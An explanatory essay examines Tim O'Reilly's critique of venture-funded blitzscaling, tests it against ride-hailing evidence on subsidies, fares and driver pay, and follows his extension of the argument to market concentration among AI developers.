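# Tim O'Reilly's critique of blitzscaling and his argument that "AI Has an Uber Problem"

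## Who Tim O'Reilly is and what blitzscaling means

Blitzscaling means growing a company by putting speed ahead of efficiency, before anyone can know whether the growth will pay off. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the professional network LinkedIn, and the entrepreneur Chris Yeh made the case for it in their 2018 book *Blitzscaling*. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher and investor, argues that the practice does a good deal of harm because venture investors who subsidize prices below cost buy dominance for the company they have picked, and competition never tests whether it deserved to win. He made this argument in 2019, using the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft as his main example, and applied it to AI developers in his March 2024 essay "AI Has an Uber Problem".

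### A publisher outside the venture race

Much of O'Reilly's argument comes from his own experience in business. His company, O'Reilly Media, began as a technical-writing consultancy, moved into computer books and then conferences, and launched an online subscription library in 2000. He started the company with $500 and never took venture capital. (His accounts of the founding date differ. *Supermoney*, a chapter of his 2017 book *WTF?*, says he started in 1983 with $500 worth of used furniture and office equipment, while his 2019 essay, *The fundamental problem with Silicon Valley's favorite growth strategy*, puts the start forty years earlier.) The company grew through sales and some ordinary borrowing, and by 2017 its annual revenue was close to $200 million.

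O'Reilly has a financial interest in these arguments. He is a founding partner of O'Reilly AlphaTech Ventures (OATV), a venture firm that grew out of an in-house fund and has backed heavily financed companies such as Foursquare and Figma, so he criticizes venture capital as an insider. OATV also runs indie.vc, which his partner Bryce Roberts proposed in 2015 to finance start-ups that aim for profit instead of a sale or a stock-market listing. Its investors are repaid from the company's earnings, or convert their loan to shares if the founders later decide to raise venture capital. An essay against blitzscaling therefore also helps promote indie.vc. As a publisher with a large library of technical books, O'Reilly also has a commercial interest in whether AI developers pay for the text they use.

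Twice in the 1990s, O'Reilly had a product in a market that was about to grow rapidly and chose not to compete for capital. The first was the Global Network Navigator (GNN), launched in 1993, which O'Reilly calls the first web portal and the first website supported by advertising. His company put its publishing profits into GNN for two years, but keeping up with the web's growth would have required so much outside money that he would have had to give up control. He sold GNN to America Online (AOL) in 1995 for $15 million. Yahoo, which started later, took venture capital and became the leading portal. The second product was WebSite, which O'Reilly describes as the first commercial web server for Windows and dates to 1996. It grew into a multimillion-dollar product line before Netscape, which had raised tens of millions in venture capital, took the market.

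O'Reilly tells these stories without regret, and he adds that Google later overtook Yahoo and that Microsoft defeated Netscape. A defender of blitzscaling could use the same stories to support it, since in both markets the company with more capital beat the company with less, and O'Reilly himself saw no way to keep up with the web without massive investment. His experience supports the narrower point that a founder can stay out of such a race and still build a large, profitable company in a neighboring market.

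### How a venture fund makes its money

In 1994 the venture capitalist Bill Janeway took O'Reilly to lunch, asked about his plans and told him, "We will never invest in your company, and you don't want our money." The reason is the arithmetic of a venture fund.

A fund raises money mostly from outside investors, puts it into start-ups during its first two or three years, and has about ten years to pay it back. Most of the start-ups fail. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of twenty companies and hopes to triple its $100 million. If fifteen lose everything and four only return their stake, the last one has to bring in $280 million, fifty-six times what the fund paid. A company growing steadily towards a few million dollars of profit won't produce that return. The fund may do better if all twenty try to become enormous, even if that makes each one more likely to fail. The founder has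 only one company and so carries a very different risk. Big winners are also scarce. The Nation's *Age of the Unicorn* cites a 2013 count by the investor Aileen Lee, in which 0.07 percent of venture-backed software start-ups were "unicorns", companies valued at a billion dollars or more.

This arithmetic suits markets with network effects, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A telephone, for example, is useless if only one person has one. Whoever gets big first in such a market is hard to catch, so investors will pay for fast growth, often by subsidizing prices below what the service costs to provide. If a ride costs $15 to provide and sells for $10, investors cover the other $5. *Unicorns Cheshire cats and the new dilemmas of entrepreneurial finance* (2019) describes how new entrants with enough capital can bear losses long enough to displace established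 firms.

Economists call it predatory pricing when a seller prices below cost to drive out rivals and charge more once they are gone, and recoupment when the later prices earn back the losses. A company that recoups its losses may also collect economic rent, which is income above what it would need to stay in the market. For example, the owner of the only bridge across a river collects rent when the toll is far above the cost of upkeep. In *AI, Algorithms, Antitrust, and the Economy*, an archive of his economic writing, O'Reilly emphasizes that rent is excess income from control over a limited resource.

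### What *WTF?* said about Uber and venture money

*WTF? What's the Future and Why It's Up to Us* came out in October 2017, a year before Hoffman and Yeh's book, but the word "blitzscaling" was already in use. O'Reilly quotes Roberts complaining that founders have learned to think billion-dollar exits go only to those who follow a set playbook for "blitzscaling".

The later argument draws most on the book's account of supermoney, a term O'Reilly takes from the financial writer George Goodman's 1972 book *Supermoney*. Supermoney is stock valued on the future profits investors expect, which the company can spend now. O'Reilly saw this happen when he sold GNN. AOL bought GNN and two other internet businesses for about $100 million in its own shares. Investors concluded that AOL was becoming an internet company, and its market value rose by many billions of dollars. The AOL shares O'Reilly received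 rose in value to $50 million.

He measures the effect with the price-earnings ratio, the price of a share divided by a year's profit per share. When he was writing, the ratio was about 26 for the S&P 500 and 188 for Amazon. O'Reilly calls this multiplication of profit into stock value magical, which is an overstatement, because a share is a claim on every future year's profit. If a company pays out all its profit, investors want a yearly return *r*, and profits grow at a steady rate *g*, the ratio should be 1/(*r* − *g*). With *r* at 8 percent and *g* at 4 percent, that gives 25. O'Reilly has a point about Amazon, though, because at a ratio of 188 the gap between *r* and *g* is only about half a percentage point, and the price depends almost entirely on what buyers believe about the distant future.

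Companies can use this kind of stock, or supermoney, to buy other companies, hire engineers through stock options, and keep operating at a loss for years. O'Reilly Media once valued a possible acquisition at about $13 million, based on its sales and growth. A venture-financed rival paid $40 million for it. The rival's own shares were valued at five or more times what a comparable private company would fetch.

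O'Reilly acknowledges that Uber beat taxis on availability and convenience, but asks, without answering, whether it could have overpowered them so easily without billions of dollars to subsidize fares and pay incentives to drivers. He writes that funding this kind of innovation is arguably what capital markets are for, but that the same capital can also wipe out existing businesses and put nothing sustainable in their place. In his introduction to *WTF?*, he compares Uber, which was losing $2 billion a year after eight years, with Amazon, which lost a total of $2.9 billion over its first five. He argues that only a business that supports itself without investors' help is sure to last.

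In the chapter *Learning from Lyft and Uber*, he also reports the charge that the two companies were "dumping", another name for predatory pricing. He follows it with their answer, that low fares bring in so many riders and drivers that the market sustains itself and recruiting both gets cheaper. O'Reilly doesn't choose between the two accounts. Most of the chapter treats Uber and Lyft as a pattern for other businesses to learn from, and readers of his later essays may be surprised at how much he admired them. In the introduction he calls them unicorns, by which he means things that seem unbelievable at first, change how the world works and give rise to an ecosystem of new services and jobs, whatever their valuation.

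In *WTF?*, O'Reilly judges companies by whether they create more value than they capture. His model is Google, which estimated that it added $165 billion to its American customers' economic activity in 2015, nearly five times its US revenue, though a company's estimate of its own benefits warrants some skepticism. He also praises the crowdfunding site Kickstarter for its take rate of only 5 percent. The take rate is the share of a customer's payment that a platform keeps instead of passing on to the supplier.

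Platforms depend on other people's work, such as that of drivers, app developers and video makers. "When platforms take too much of the value for themselves, they lose their way," O'Reilly writes. Suppliers who can no longer earn a living stop supplying, or lack the means to make anything new. In the chapter *Work on Stuff That Matters*, he raises the same worry about drivers' income when Uber or Lyft cut fares to displace competitors. This is plausible, but in *WTF?* O'Reilly presents it more as a warning than as a tested finding. He doesn't specify what share is too much, and he presents YouTube, which keeps 45 percent of the advertising money, as a success.

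### Hoffman and Yeh's case for speed

Hoffman worked at the payments company PayPal in its early days, co-founded LinkedIn and became a partner at the venture firm Greylock. In *Blitzscaling*, he and Yeh classify growth by whether a company puts efficiency or speed first and whether it knows its market yet.

| | Efficiency first | Speed first |
|---|---|---|
| **Market still uncertain** | Classic start-up growth | Blitzscaling |
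| **Market well understood** | Classic scale-up growth | Fastscaling |

In the usual sequence, a start-up grows efficiently until it reaches product-market fit, meaning that enough customers want its product at a price that can sustain it. Then the company blitzscales, and it slows down again once it leads its market.

Hoffman and Yeh argue that caution is sensible in an established market, where waste eats into profit, but risky in a market that a new technology has just opened. Rivals in a new market are racing for a position that only one or two of them will hold, and a careful company may be too late. They therefore put speed ahead of efficiency: "If you win, efficiency isn't that important; if you lose, efficiency is completely irrelevant." *The Blitzscaling Basics* (Hoffman and Yeh, 2019) calls the prize "first-scaler advantage". Once a company is visibly ahead, talented people want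 to work there and investors commit more easily, which helps it extend its lead. Competitors often push a company to grow sooner than it planned. Airbnb expanded across Europe years before it would have chosen to, because a copycat had appeared there.

Their prime example is Amazon, whose revenue grew from $5.1 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999. Critics complained for years about its lack of profits, but by 2016 its operations were generating more than $16 billion in cash a year, most of which it reinvested. Hoffman and Yeh say blitzscaling risks a bigger and more embarrassing failure than ordinary growth does, and they tell founders to stake their money on a few hypotheses they can watch closely. In GIC's *Reid Hoffman on Blitzscaling* (2019), an interview with the Singaporean investment fund, Hoffman calls blitzscaling a response to competition and not a goal in itself.

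Hoffman and Yeh don't recommend blitzscaling to every company. O'Reilly thinks well of this part of their book and takes four conditions from it. The market has to be very large. Growing faster than competitors has to bring a lasting advantage, as network effects can. The company needs an efficient way to reach customers. It also needs high gross margins, meaning that a large share of revenue is left after the direct cost of serving customers.

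The margin condition matters because it affects whether a company can grow out of its losses. A company that keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales after direct costs can do so by spreading research and overheads over more sales. One that spends $1.20 to serve each dollar of sales loses more as it sells more, unless growth lowers that cost or lets the company raise its price.

Hoffman uses his own experience at PayPal as an example of blitzscaling. In 2000 the company was growing by 5 percent a day, fast enough to double every two weeks. The service was free, and when people paid by credit card, PayPal absorbed the 3 percent processing charge. Hoffman told Peter Thiel, the chief executive, that they could stand on the roof throwing off stacks of hundred-dollar bills and still lose money more slowly than PayPal was. The company also covered the cost of card fraud while it developed better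 ways to detect fraud.

PayPal then had so many users that businesses would pay to accept it. Most customers agreed to pay by bank transfer, which costs far less than a card payment, and eBay bought the company for $1.5 billion. In this case, a subsidized price did lead to a business that could support itself, but the margins came later. In *Blitzscaling*, an account of a talk by Hoffman at the Computer History Museum, Hackford (2019) notes that PayPal's exponential growth began before it had a business model. Anyone checking PayPal against the four conditions in 2000 would have had to guess whether it met the last one.

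Hoffman and Yeh also address the harm that fast-growing companies can do to other people. In *Responsible Blitzscaling*, a chapter they posted online in 2018, they ask founders to sort risks by whether the company understands them and whether they could bring down a whole system. They say some risks call for immediate action. For others, a company can use a temporary fix, as PayPal did with card fraud, or firmly commit to dealing with them later. It can leave small, local problems alone.

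They also answer Louis Brandeis, the future Supreme Court justice, who told Congress in 1911 that a corporation may grow too large for a free people to tolerate. They reply that the trusts of that time controlled steel and oil, so buyers had nowhere else to go, whereas Apple and Amazon have to win their customers every day. They would rather have many powerful companies checking one another than a government breaking up the biggest, and they warn that slowing a country's own companies makes room for less responsible foreign ones. Their reply to Brandeis holds only as long as customers can leave, and blitzscaling makes leaving harder because it aims for a lead no rival can close.

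## O'Reilly's case against subsidized growth, tested on ride-hailing

In February 2019, Uber and Lyft were about to go public. Neither was profitable, but Lyft was rumored to be worth $15 billion or more and Uber $120 billion. That month O'Reilly published his full case against blitzscaling in an essay for the business news site Quartz, which O'Reilly Media also put on its site. He asked how ride-hailing would have developed if nobody had been able to raise billions of dollars to dominate it.

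### How investors chose the winners

O'Reilly's first complaint is that investors "anointed the winners rather than letting the market decide". Customers had little chance to compare the companies at prices that reflected their costs. O'Reilly credits the idea for ride-hailing to Sunil Paul, who filed a patent on GPS-based car sharing in 2000. In 2012 Paul launched Sidecar, which let ordinary people give taxi-style rides in their own cars. Logan Green and John Zimmer, who ran a long-distance ride-sharing service, heard about Sidecar and launched Lyft about three months after it. Uber, which then sent out chauffeured cars, issued a press release announcing its own version the day before Lyft's launch, but had no such service yet.

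Sidecar had raised $35.5 million by the time it closed in 2015. Lyft had raised $2 billion and Uber $7.3 billion, more than 200 times Sidecar's total. Uber and Lyft used the money to offer fares that taxis couldn't match. O'Reilly estimates that they spent 55 percent of net revenue on driver incentives, discounts, sales and marketing. A newcomer would have had to match those losses before it could find out whether riders preferred its service. He concludes that the subsidies largely closed the market to new ideas from other companies.

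The funding totals don't prove that money decided the race, since investors may have given Uber more because it was already growing faster. O'Reilly's own history also includes other causes, such as Uber ignoring regulations while its smaller rivals tried to change them, even though its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, had earlier said of using ordinary drivers, "It would be illegal." The money also didn't buy Uber a monopoly. Lyft gained market share, and the price war cost Uber most in the cities where it had the largest share, because it was losing money on more rides there.

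### A company as something to sell

O'Reilly then asks whether a company that can't cover its own costs is a business. He thinks many are really financial instruments, built for their owners to sell. He compares their investors to people at a horse race who can cash a winning ticket long before the race is over. Investors can cash out early because of what he had earlier called supermoney, stock that buyers value for profits the company hasn't made yet.

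His evidence is a count by the finance professor Jay Ritter. By October 2018, 83 percent of the companies that had gone public that year were unprofitable, slightly more than the 81 percent just before the dot-com crash of 2000. The count shows that investors could sell out of unprofitable companies, but it is weak evidence of subsidized prices, because a company can be unprofitable for other reasons, as a biotechnology company is while it tests its first drug.

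O'Reilly objects that companies that could have survived on modest growth lose their funding when they stop looking like winners, and that founders who keep raising money own less and less of what they built. He later criticized the same "betting economy" in a 2021 essay, *The End of Silicon Valley as We Know It?*

### Survivors on both sides

Hoffman and Yeh present Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Facebook as companies that blitzscaled. O'Reilly calls this revisionist history. Google raised only $36 million before going public, about as much as Sidecar, and was already very profitable. Facebook raised $2.3 billion but ran close to break-even from fairly early on. Amazon took $108 million in venture capital. He argues that these companies grew fast because they had better products and business models.

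Amazon fits this argument least well. Jeff Bezos borrowed billions against the cash from sales, so the venture capital figure leaves out most of Amazon's outside funding. O'Reilly acknowledges that Amazon arguably did follow Hoffman and Yeh's path.

He also calls blitzscaling "survivorship bias masquerading as a strategy". People study PayPal, which found a source of revenue in time, and forget the hundreds or thousands of dot-com companies that never did. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to his own examples. Google survived, and so did the self-funded companies he admires, such as the email-marketing firm Mailchimp, with $490 million in annual revenue and no venture capital. O'Reilly doesn't compare failure rates among similar companies that scaled early and late, which would be a better test.

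### Where O'Reilly accepts blitzscaling

O'Reilly calls blitzscaling a good strategy for Airbnb, which had strong network effects and a solid path to profit. He also accepts that without it, red tape might have stopped Uber, Lyft and Airbnb. He was tempted to move fast himself as a board member of Code for America, a nonprofit founded by his wife, Jennifer Pahlka. The group had a cheap, automated way to clear old criminal records and wanted to show it to state governments before they signed expensive contracts with older vendors.

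His point about red tape matters because it applies to his main example. If taxi rules would have kept ride-hailing out, the alternative to a subsidized market may have been no market. But this is a better argument for speed than for low prices. A company can enter a city quickly and fight its regulators while charging what a ride costs, although it will probably have fewer riders supporting it.

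O'Reilly offers indie.vc as an alternative, with loans that companies can repay out of earnings. Bryce Roberts reported that its companies had on average more than doubled their revenue in the first year. Women led more than half of them, while 98 percent of ordinary venture money went to men. The growth figures are the fund's own, and some of the companies were very small. Nice Healthcare, which O'Reilly singles out, had just over $1 million in annual recurring revenue after growing 400 percent. These results are encouraging for founders who want to build such companies, but they don't show that anyone could have financed a national ride-hailing network this way. O'Reilly found an unexpected ally in Bill Gurley of the venture firm Benchmark, an early Uber investor, who tweeted that the vast majority of entrepreneurs should not take venture capital.

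Hoffman and Yeh replied on Hoffman's website in March 2019, promising advice on "how to grow quickly, not recklessly". They begin by describing O'Reilly's essay as an impassioned argument that their book encourages irresponsible or even dangerous behavior, and as a defense of going slow. O'Reilly does praise the tortoise over the hare, but his position is more complicated, as his remarks on Airbnb and Code for America show.

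Software Engineering Daily's *Blitzscaling with Chris Yeh* (2019), the notes to a podcast interview, offers a more specific defense. According to the notes, many food-delivery start-ups failed because their prices were too low. They lost money on their orders and attracted customers with no loyalty to them. On this view, heavy subsidy is a way of blitzscaling badly, although it worked for PayPal.

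### Venture predation

O'Reilly's essay doesn't fully explain why subsidies would pay. If rivals can come back as soon as the price goes up, the company may never recover its losses. Two law professors, Wansley and Weinstein (2023), argue in *Venture Predation* that the early investors can profit even if it never does. Venture capitalists give a start-up the cash to sell below cost and take a dominant share of the market, then sell their shares to people who believe that it can raise prices later.

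Suppose again that a ride costing $15 to provide sells for $10. Early investors pay $1 billion for 40 percent of the company, which covers the $5 loss on each of 200 million rides, and the rivals drop out. Stock-market investors now expect the company to sell 200 million rides a year at $17, for a yearly profit of $400 million, and value it at fifteen times that profit, or $6 billion. The early investors sell their 40 percent for $2.4 billion and more than double their money. If a new rival then forces the fare down to $15, the profit disappears, the new shareholders take the loss, and riders never pay back any of the $1 billion.

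The new shareholders don't have to be confident that the $17 fare will hold. Suppose they think it will hold with probability *p*, and that the company is worthless otherwise. They will pay *p* × $6 billion for the whole company, which makes the early investors' stake worth *p* × $2.4 billion. That is more than the original $1 billion if *p* is above about 42 percent.

Benchmark put $11 million into Uber in an early round and made about $5.8 billion, according to Wansley and Weinstein. Uber lost $3 billion or more in each of the three years before it went public in 2019. Its executives still told investors to expect an adjusted profit margin of 25 percent once "competitive pressures" eased.

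Wansley and Weinstein add that secrecy helps. A private company doesn't have to publish its accounts, so rivals and their lenders may mistake a subsidy for greater efficiency and give up. The company becomes vulnerable when it goes public and has to disclose its finances. The office-rental company WeWork, another of their examples, collapsed soon after it filed to go public.

They concede that riders enjoyed the cheap fares, but they identify several harms besides any later price rise. When rivals leave the market, the inventions they would have made are lost. A taxi driver who sees Uber's subsidized pay may borrow to buy a car, then be unable to afford it when the subsidy ends. Investors could also have put their billions into new technology.

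### Why such cases are hard to win

Predatory pricing is illegal in the United States, but the Supreme Court set a demanding test for it in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993). A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant's prices were below an appropriate measure of its costs, and that the defendant had a "reasonable prospect" or a "dangerous probability" of recouping its losses. To prove the second point, the plaintiff has to show that the low prices could drive rivals out or push them into raising their own prices, and that it would then stay hard for new competitors to enter long enough for the defendant to recoup its losses.

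The Court reasoned that without recoupment, customers get lower prices. It also drew on economists who thought predatory pricing was irrational. John McGee had argued in 1958 that a predator with a large market share loses more than its rivals do, which is what O'Reilly saw happen to Uber in its price war with Lyft. McGee added that the rivals can close temporarily and return when prices rise.

In the example above, the company could cite the new rival as evidence that it never had a realistic chance of recouping its losses. The early investors would keep their $1.4 billion gain. Wansley and Weinstein would therefore drop the recoupment requirement, or let plaintiffs meet it by proving that investors bought shares because they expected recoupment. The legal scholar Robert Bork pressed the standard objection that suits over low prices discourage companies from making honest price cuts.

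### Uber's profits and fares since 2019

Uber reported its first operating profit for the second quarter of 2023, and Wansley and Weinstein weren't sure it could do so again. Uber has since become very profitable. SQ Magazine puts its 2025 free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, at $10 billion, about two fifths of the roughly $24 billion Uber had raised from private investors. The people who believed in 2019 that Uber would eventually make money were right. It is harder to say how much of this came from riders, because Uber also earns money from food delivery and advertising.

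Fares have also risen. Wansley and Weinstein cite a 92 percent increase in ride prices between January 2018 and July 2021, a period that ended in a driver shortage. Business Insider's *The cost of Uber and Lyft rides rose nearly 10% last year* reports that fares rose again in 2025 and that most riders said they were cutting back.

A higher fare isn't enough to show recoupment. In the invented example, raising the fare by half, from $10 to $15, earns the company nothing, and only the part above $15 pays back losses. The real cost of a ride has also been changing. The Drive's *20% of your Uber fare actually goes to insurance alone* reports an estimate by the data firm Gridwise that insurance takes 21 percent of the average fare.

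Price differences between riders are a better hint of market power. Consumer Reports compared what people would pay for the same trips at the same time on 30 routes and found a median gap of 42.4 percent between the highest and lowest price groups. Discounts account for some of the gap, but differences that large would be hard to sustain if most riders checked both apps before booking.

### How much of the fare drivers get

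In 2019, O'Reilly worried less about riders than about drivers. He thought companies that had to justify billions in investment would be under pressure to spend less on drivers and eventually replace them with autonomous vehicles. The take rate is the obvious evidence to check, but estimates of it vary widely.

Len Sherman of Columbia Business School has the highest estimates of Uber's share of fares. Westfield's *Uber's Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) describes his analysis of nine years of records from three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, covering about 50,000 trips. He found that Uber's share passed 50 percent in some cities in 2026, up from 15 to 20 percent about a decade earlier. Uber disputes this and says it kept an average of 21 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to the trade newsletter The Rideshare Guy. *FairFare* (2025) reports an average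 of 30 percent across 76,625 rides by 45 drivers between 2017 and 2024, though an average over so many years could hide a steep rise.

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. *Unpacking Uber and Lyft's Predatory Take Rates* (2025), by the workers' advocacy group NELP, gives an example in which Uber reported a take rate of 17 percent while the driver received 45 percent of what riders paid. Uber attributed the other 38 percent to taxes and operating expenses. NELP counts everything the driver doesn't get as part of the take rate, which makes it 55 percent. It also points out that Uber doesn't subtract drivers' fuel and maintenance costs from their share.

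NELP's measure is right for a driver who wants to know where the fare went, but recoupment depends on what Uber keeps after paying its own costs. If insurance takes about 21 percent of a fare, it could explain most of the gap between Sherman's 50 percent and Uber's 21 percent. The same caution applies to Drivers Union's *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), which uses tax data to show that the amount Uber retained per trip in Seattle rose from $4.69 in 2019 to $13.06 in 2024, more than twice as fast as driver pay.

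The most detailed evidence comes from Britain. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024 by 258 Uber drivers, who had used their legal right to obtain their data from the company. In early 2023 Uber began to introduce dynamic pricing in Britain, which sets the rider's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Before that, it had taken a fixed 25 percent.

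Afterwards Uber's mean take rate was still 25 percent, as the company says, but the median rose to 29 percent, and Uber took its largest shares from the most expensive trips. This lets it keep more money at the same average rate. If Uber takes 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £30 fare, its average rate is 25 percent, but it keeps £13 of the £40 instead of the £10 it would keep at a flat 25 percent. Binns and colleagues found that the amount Uber kept per driver-hour, before its other costs, grew by 38 percent, from £8.47 in 2020–2022 to £11.70 in 2023–2024. They mention adjusting pay for inflation but not this figure, so general price rises may account for part of the increase.

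Average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a job, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation and before drivers' expenses. Uber prefers to count only the time spent driving to and carrying passengers, and by that measure pay fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91. So most of the loss came from longer waits. Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The drivers were volunteers, out of about 100,000 in the country, and those with complaints may have been more likely to join. The study also can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand or in the number of drivers.

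In the United States, Sherman calculated that drivers' average monthly income fell 17 percent in 2023, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers protest Uber's black box fare system*. But Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy* reports that gross pay per trip reached a record $15.78 in the second quarter of 2026, up 7.6 percent from a year earlier. Both could be true of the same drivers if they are waiting longer between trips, as British drivers were.

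### Competition, riders' gains and the missing comparison

These findings fit O'Reilly's worry about drivers fairly well, at least in Britain. They fit classic predatory pricing less well, because Lyft is still operating. It had about a quarter of the US market in May 2023, according to figures cited by Wansley and Weinstein. In February 2024 it promised drivers at least 70 percent of what riders pay each week, after external fees. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026), which studies that promise, calls ride-hailing "a highly competitive market". That may overstate the competition, since Uber and Lyft both increased their share of fares in 2025, and two companies can keep prices high without either driving the other out.

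Defenders of fast growth can also point to the riders. Riders and drivers received a large part of the money that investors lost during the years of subsidy. In New York, ride-hailing apps' share of the combined taxi and ride-hailing market rose from 12 percent in January 2015 to 76 percent in February 2020. Cheap fares could explain much of that shift, but they don't as easily explain why Uber's total bookings, which include food delivery, were still growing by 22 percent a year at the end of 2025, after years of higher prices. Many people evidently think the service is worth more than its subsidized price, as Hoffman and Yeh would hope once a blitzscaling company has slowed down.

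None of this answers O'Reilly's original question of whether, in a market without billions in subsidies, taxi companies would have had time to catch up and drivers would have received a larger share. "We'll never know," he wrote, and later evidence hasn't proved him wrong. To find out, researchers would need a group of similar cities where ride-hailing companies had to charge what a ride cost. But Uber and Lyft subsidized fares across the country while smartphones were spreading and cities were rewriting their taxi rules, and Sidecar closed before anyone could see how it would have done in an unsubsidized market.

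## How O'Reilly applied the argument to AI companies

In March 2024, five years after his essay on ride-hailing, O'Reilly made a similar case against OpenAI and its competitors in *AI Has an Uber Problem*, written for the technology news site The Information. His main complaint is that a few rich investors are choosing the winners in AI before enough companies have had a chance to try enough ideas. He offers little evidence that AI companies sell below cost, and he mostly leaves it to other work to explain how they might later take money back from customers and suppliers.

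### Venture capital as central planning

O'Reilly begins with a line from "The Use of Knowledge in Society" by the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek thought no planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is spread among millions of people who each know their own needs and costs. Prices let people act together on that knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its price goes up and manufacturers use less of it, even if they don't know why it is scarce.

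O'Reilly says that Silicon Valley's venture capitalists practice central planning, though many of them hold libertarian views. Founders compete for the approval of the investors with the most money, then use that money to attract customers, often by subsidizing prices. Companies also face the test of the stock market later than they used to, because they can raise so much privately that they put off going public.

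O'Reilly takes the phrase "capital is not a strategy" from Bill Janeway, the investor who had advised him against taking venture money in 1994. Janeway was criticizing the investment bubbles that grew out of very low interest rates after the 2007–2009 financial crisis. O'Reilly contrasts them with the dot-com boom, which he considers a "productive bubble", also Janeway's term. During that boom, investors spread smaller sums over thousands of companies, and the industry took a decade or more to become dangerously concentrated.

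The comparison with central planning is imperfect, because a state planner can ban competitors, while venture funds compete with one another and lose their money when they guess wrong. O'Reilly partly allows for this by saying that the problem grows as funding becomes concentrated in fewer hands. The separate guesses of fifty funds backing fifty companies work much like Hayek's market, but if three investors supply most of the money, a mistake they share can shape a whole industry. His argument therefore depends more on how many independent investors back AI developers than on how much they spend.

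### Building something or buying customers

O'Reilly doesn't object to large investments in themselves. He approves of how Tesla and SpaceX spent their money on research, factories, cars and rockets until their businesses could support themselves. He says Facebook also raised billions to build data centers, without subsidizing prices to attract users. Uber and Lyft had much less to build, since GPS satellites and smartphones already existed, so in his view they simply used the money to gain market power.

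By this standard, training an AI model looks more like building a Tesla factory than subsidizing a ride. A developer that spends $1 billion on training gets a new model. If it then charges $20 a month for a service that costs $30 a month to run, it is also buying customers. One company can do both, and outsiders can't tell from the total it has raised how much it spent on each.

O'Reilly accepts that training is expensive but objects to the returns that investors expect. He writes that those who put in billions expect to get back a hundred times as much. This is hard to take literally, because an investment of $10 billion would have to become $1 trillion. If that investment had bought a tenth of the company, the whole company would have to be worth $10 trillion.

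His argument still works with smaller numbers, though. Suppose investors need $50 billion from a $10 billion stake, but the stake would be worth only $20 billion in a market with several strong competitors. The $30 billion shortfall would give them a reason to want less competition, but O'Reilly also has to show how they could get rid of it.

### How a few developers could close the market

O'Reilly starts with copyright. OpenAI reportedly trained its models partly on copyrighted material from pirate sites, which led to lawsuits and settlements. O'Reilly worries about the settlements' effect on competition, even though a publisher like him might be expected to welcome them. He quotes his colleague Mike Loukides, who predicts that smaller start-ups and open-source projects "will be priced out". A lump-sum payment is hardest on small companies. For example, a $100 million license would come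 to $1 per user for a developer with 100 million users and $100 per user for one with 1 million.

Publishers like O'Reilly lose out if AI developers pay nothing for text, but large lump-sum payments would hurt the small developers he wants to encourage. He hopes owners of specialized content can adapt smaller open-source models and sell their own services, and cites his company's O'Reilly Answers as an example.

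He then turns to businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. Their software sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API), and they pay OpenAI for using it. O'Reilly calls these fees "tribute", which seems unfair without more evidence, because running a model costs money. A fee includes economic rent only if it exceeds what OpenAI would need to keep offering the service, and he gives no figures for that.

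His point about OpenAI competing with its own customers is stronger. He says OpenAI was quickly dominating image generation, video generation, speech synthesis and computer programming, where dozens or hundreds of companies might otherwise have experimented. He expects it to move into any other profitable use that outside developers discover. Users may well benefit if OpenAI's version is better or cheaper. O'Reilly is concerned about the loss of products that nobody got to try, which is hard to measure.

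His last example is the partnerships between AI developers and big cloud companies. He draws on an article by Max von Thun, who points out that much of the money for training comes from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, partly as credits for computing time. Von Thun compares these deals to "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a young one that might have become a competitor. But the partnerships could also protect competition. Sidecar closed because it couldn't raise enough money, and a developer backed by Amazon or Google is much less likely to have that problem.

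None of these examples involves selling below cost. O'Reilly comes closest to describing that in his final paragraph, where he cites The Information's reporting on Anthropic's operating margins. He suggests that the leading AI companies may, like Uber and Lyft, be able to meet investors' expectations only "by crushing all competition".

But an operating margin is what remains after research, training and overheads, as well as the direct cost of serving customers. Suppose a company earns $100 from its customers, spends $40 serving them and $120 on everything else. It loses $60, even though its customers pay far more than they cost to serve. To show that AI companies were subsidizing prices, O'Reilly would have needed their gross margins or their inference costs, the costs of running a trained model to answer requests.

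### Two kinds of rent

Seven weeks later, in *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* (2024), O'Reilly explained why successful technology companies start taking more from their users and suppliers. He divides economic rent into two kinds. Rising tide rents are the extra profits a company earns by creating something new. A drug company with a patent, for instance, can charge high prices until generic versions arrive, and the prospect of that profit encourages research. Robber baron rents come from power over people who can't easily refuse, like the share of the harvest a medieval baron sent his troops to collect.

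O'Reilly thinks companies move from rising tide rents to robber baron rents when their markets stop growing. The share of American adults using the internet rose from about 60 percent in 2000 to nearly 80 percent in 2011, then stayed at 83 percent in 2013 and 2014. Google, Amazon and Facebook could no longer rely on new users, but their share prices and the value of their employees' stock options still depended on rapid growth, so they began to get more money out of the users and suppliers they already had.

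This explanation differs from the one in his case against blitzscaling, where companies raise prices because investors want to recover their losses. Google was profitable early and had no such losses to recover. If it ended up collecting robber baron rents anyway, stopping subsidized prices won't prevent them. His warning about AI companies could then come true even if they all already charge more than their services cost.

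In April 2024, O'Reilly's argument about AI companies was still only a warning. He wrote that AI developers were in "the virtuous stage of innovation and rising tide rents", which is hard to reconcile with his complaint about tribute the month before. He expected their incentives to change once the market had consolidated.

He made the same prediction with three colleagues at University College London, Ilan Strauss, Mariana Mazzucato and Rufus Rock. In *To Better Forecast AI, We Need to Learn Where Its Money Is Pointing* (O'Reilly, Strauss and colleagues, 2024), first published as "To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money", they accept that nobody can reliably foresee what a new technology will do. But they think people can foresee the harm a company's financial incentives will cause, because companies have exploited control over scarce resources for as long as commerce has existed.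 This is reasonable about the incentive, but whether a company can act on it depends on how easily its customers can leave.

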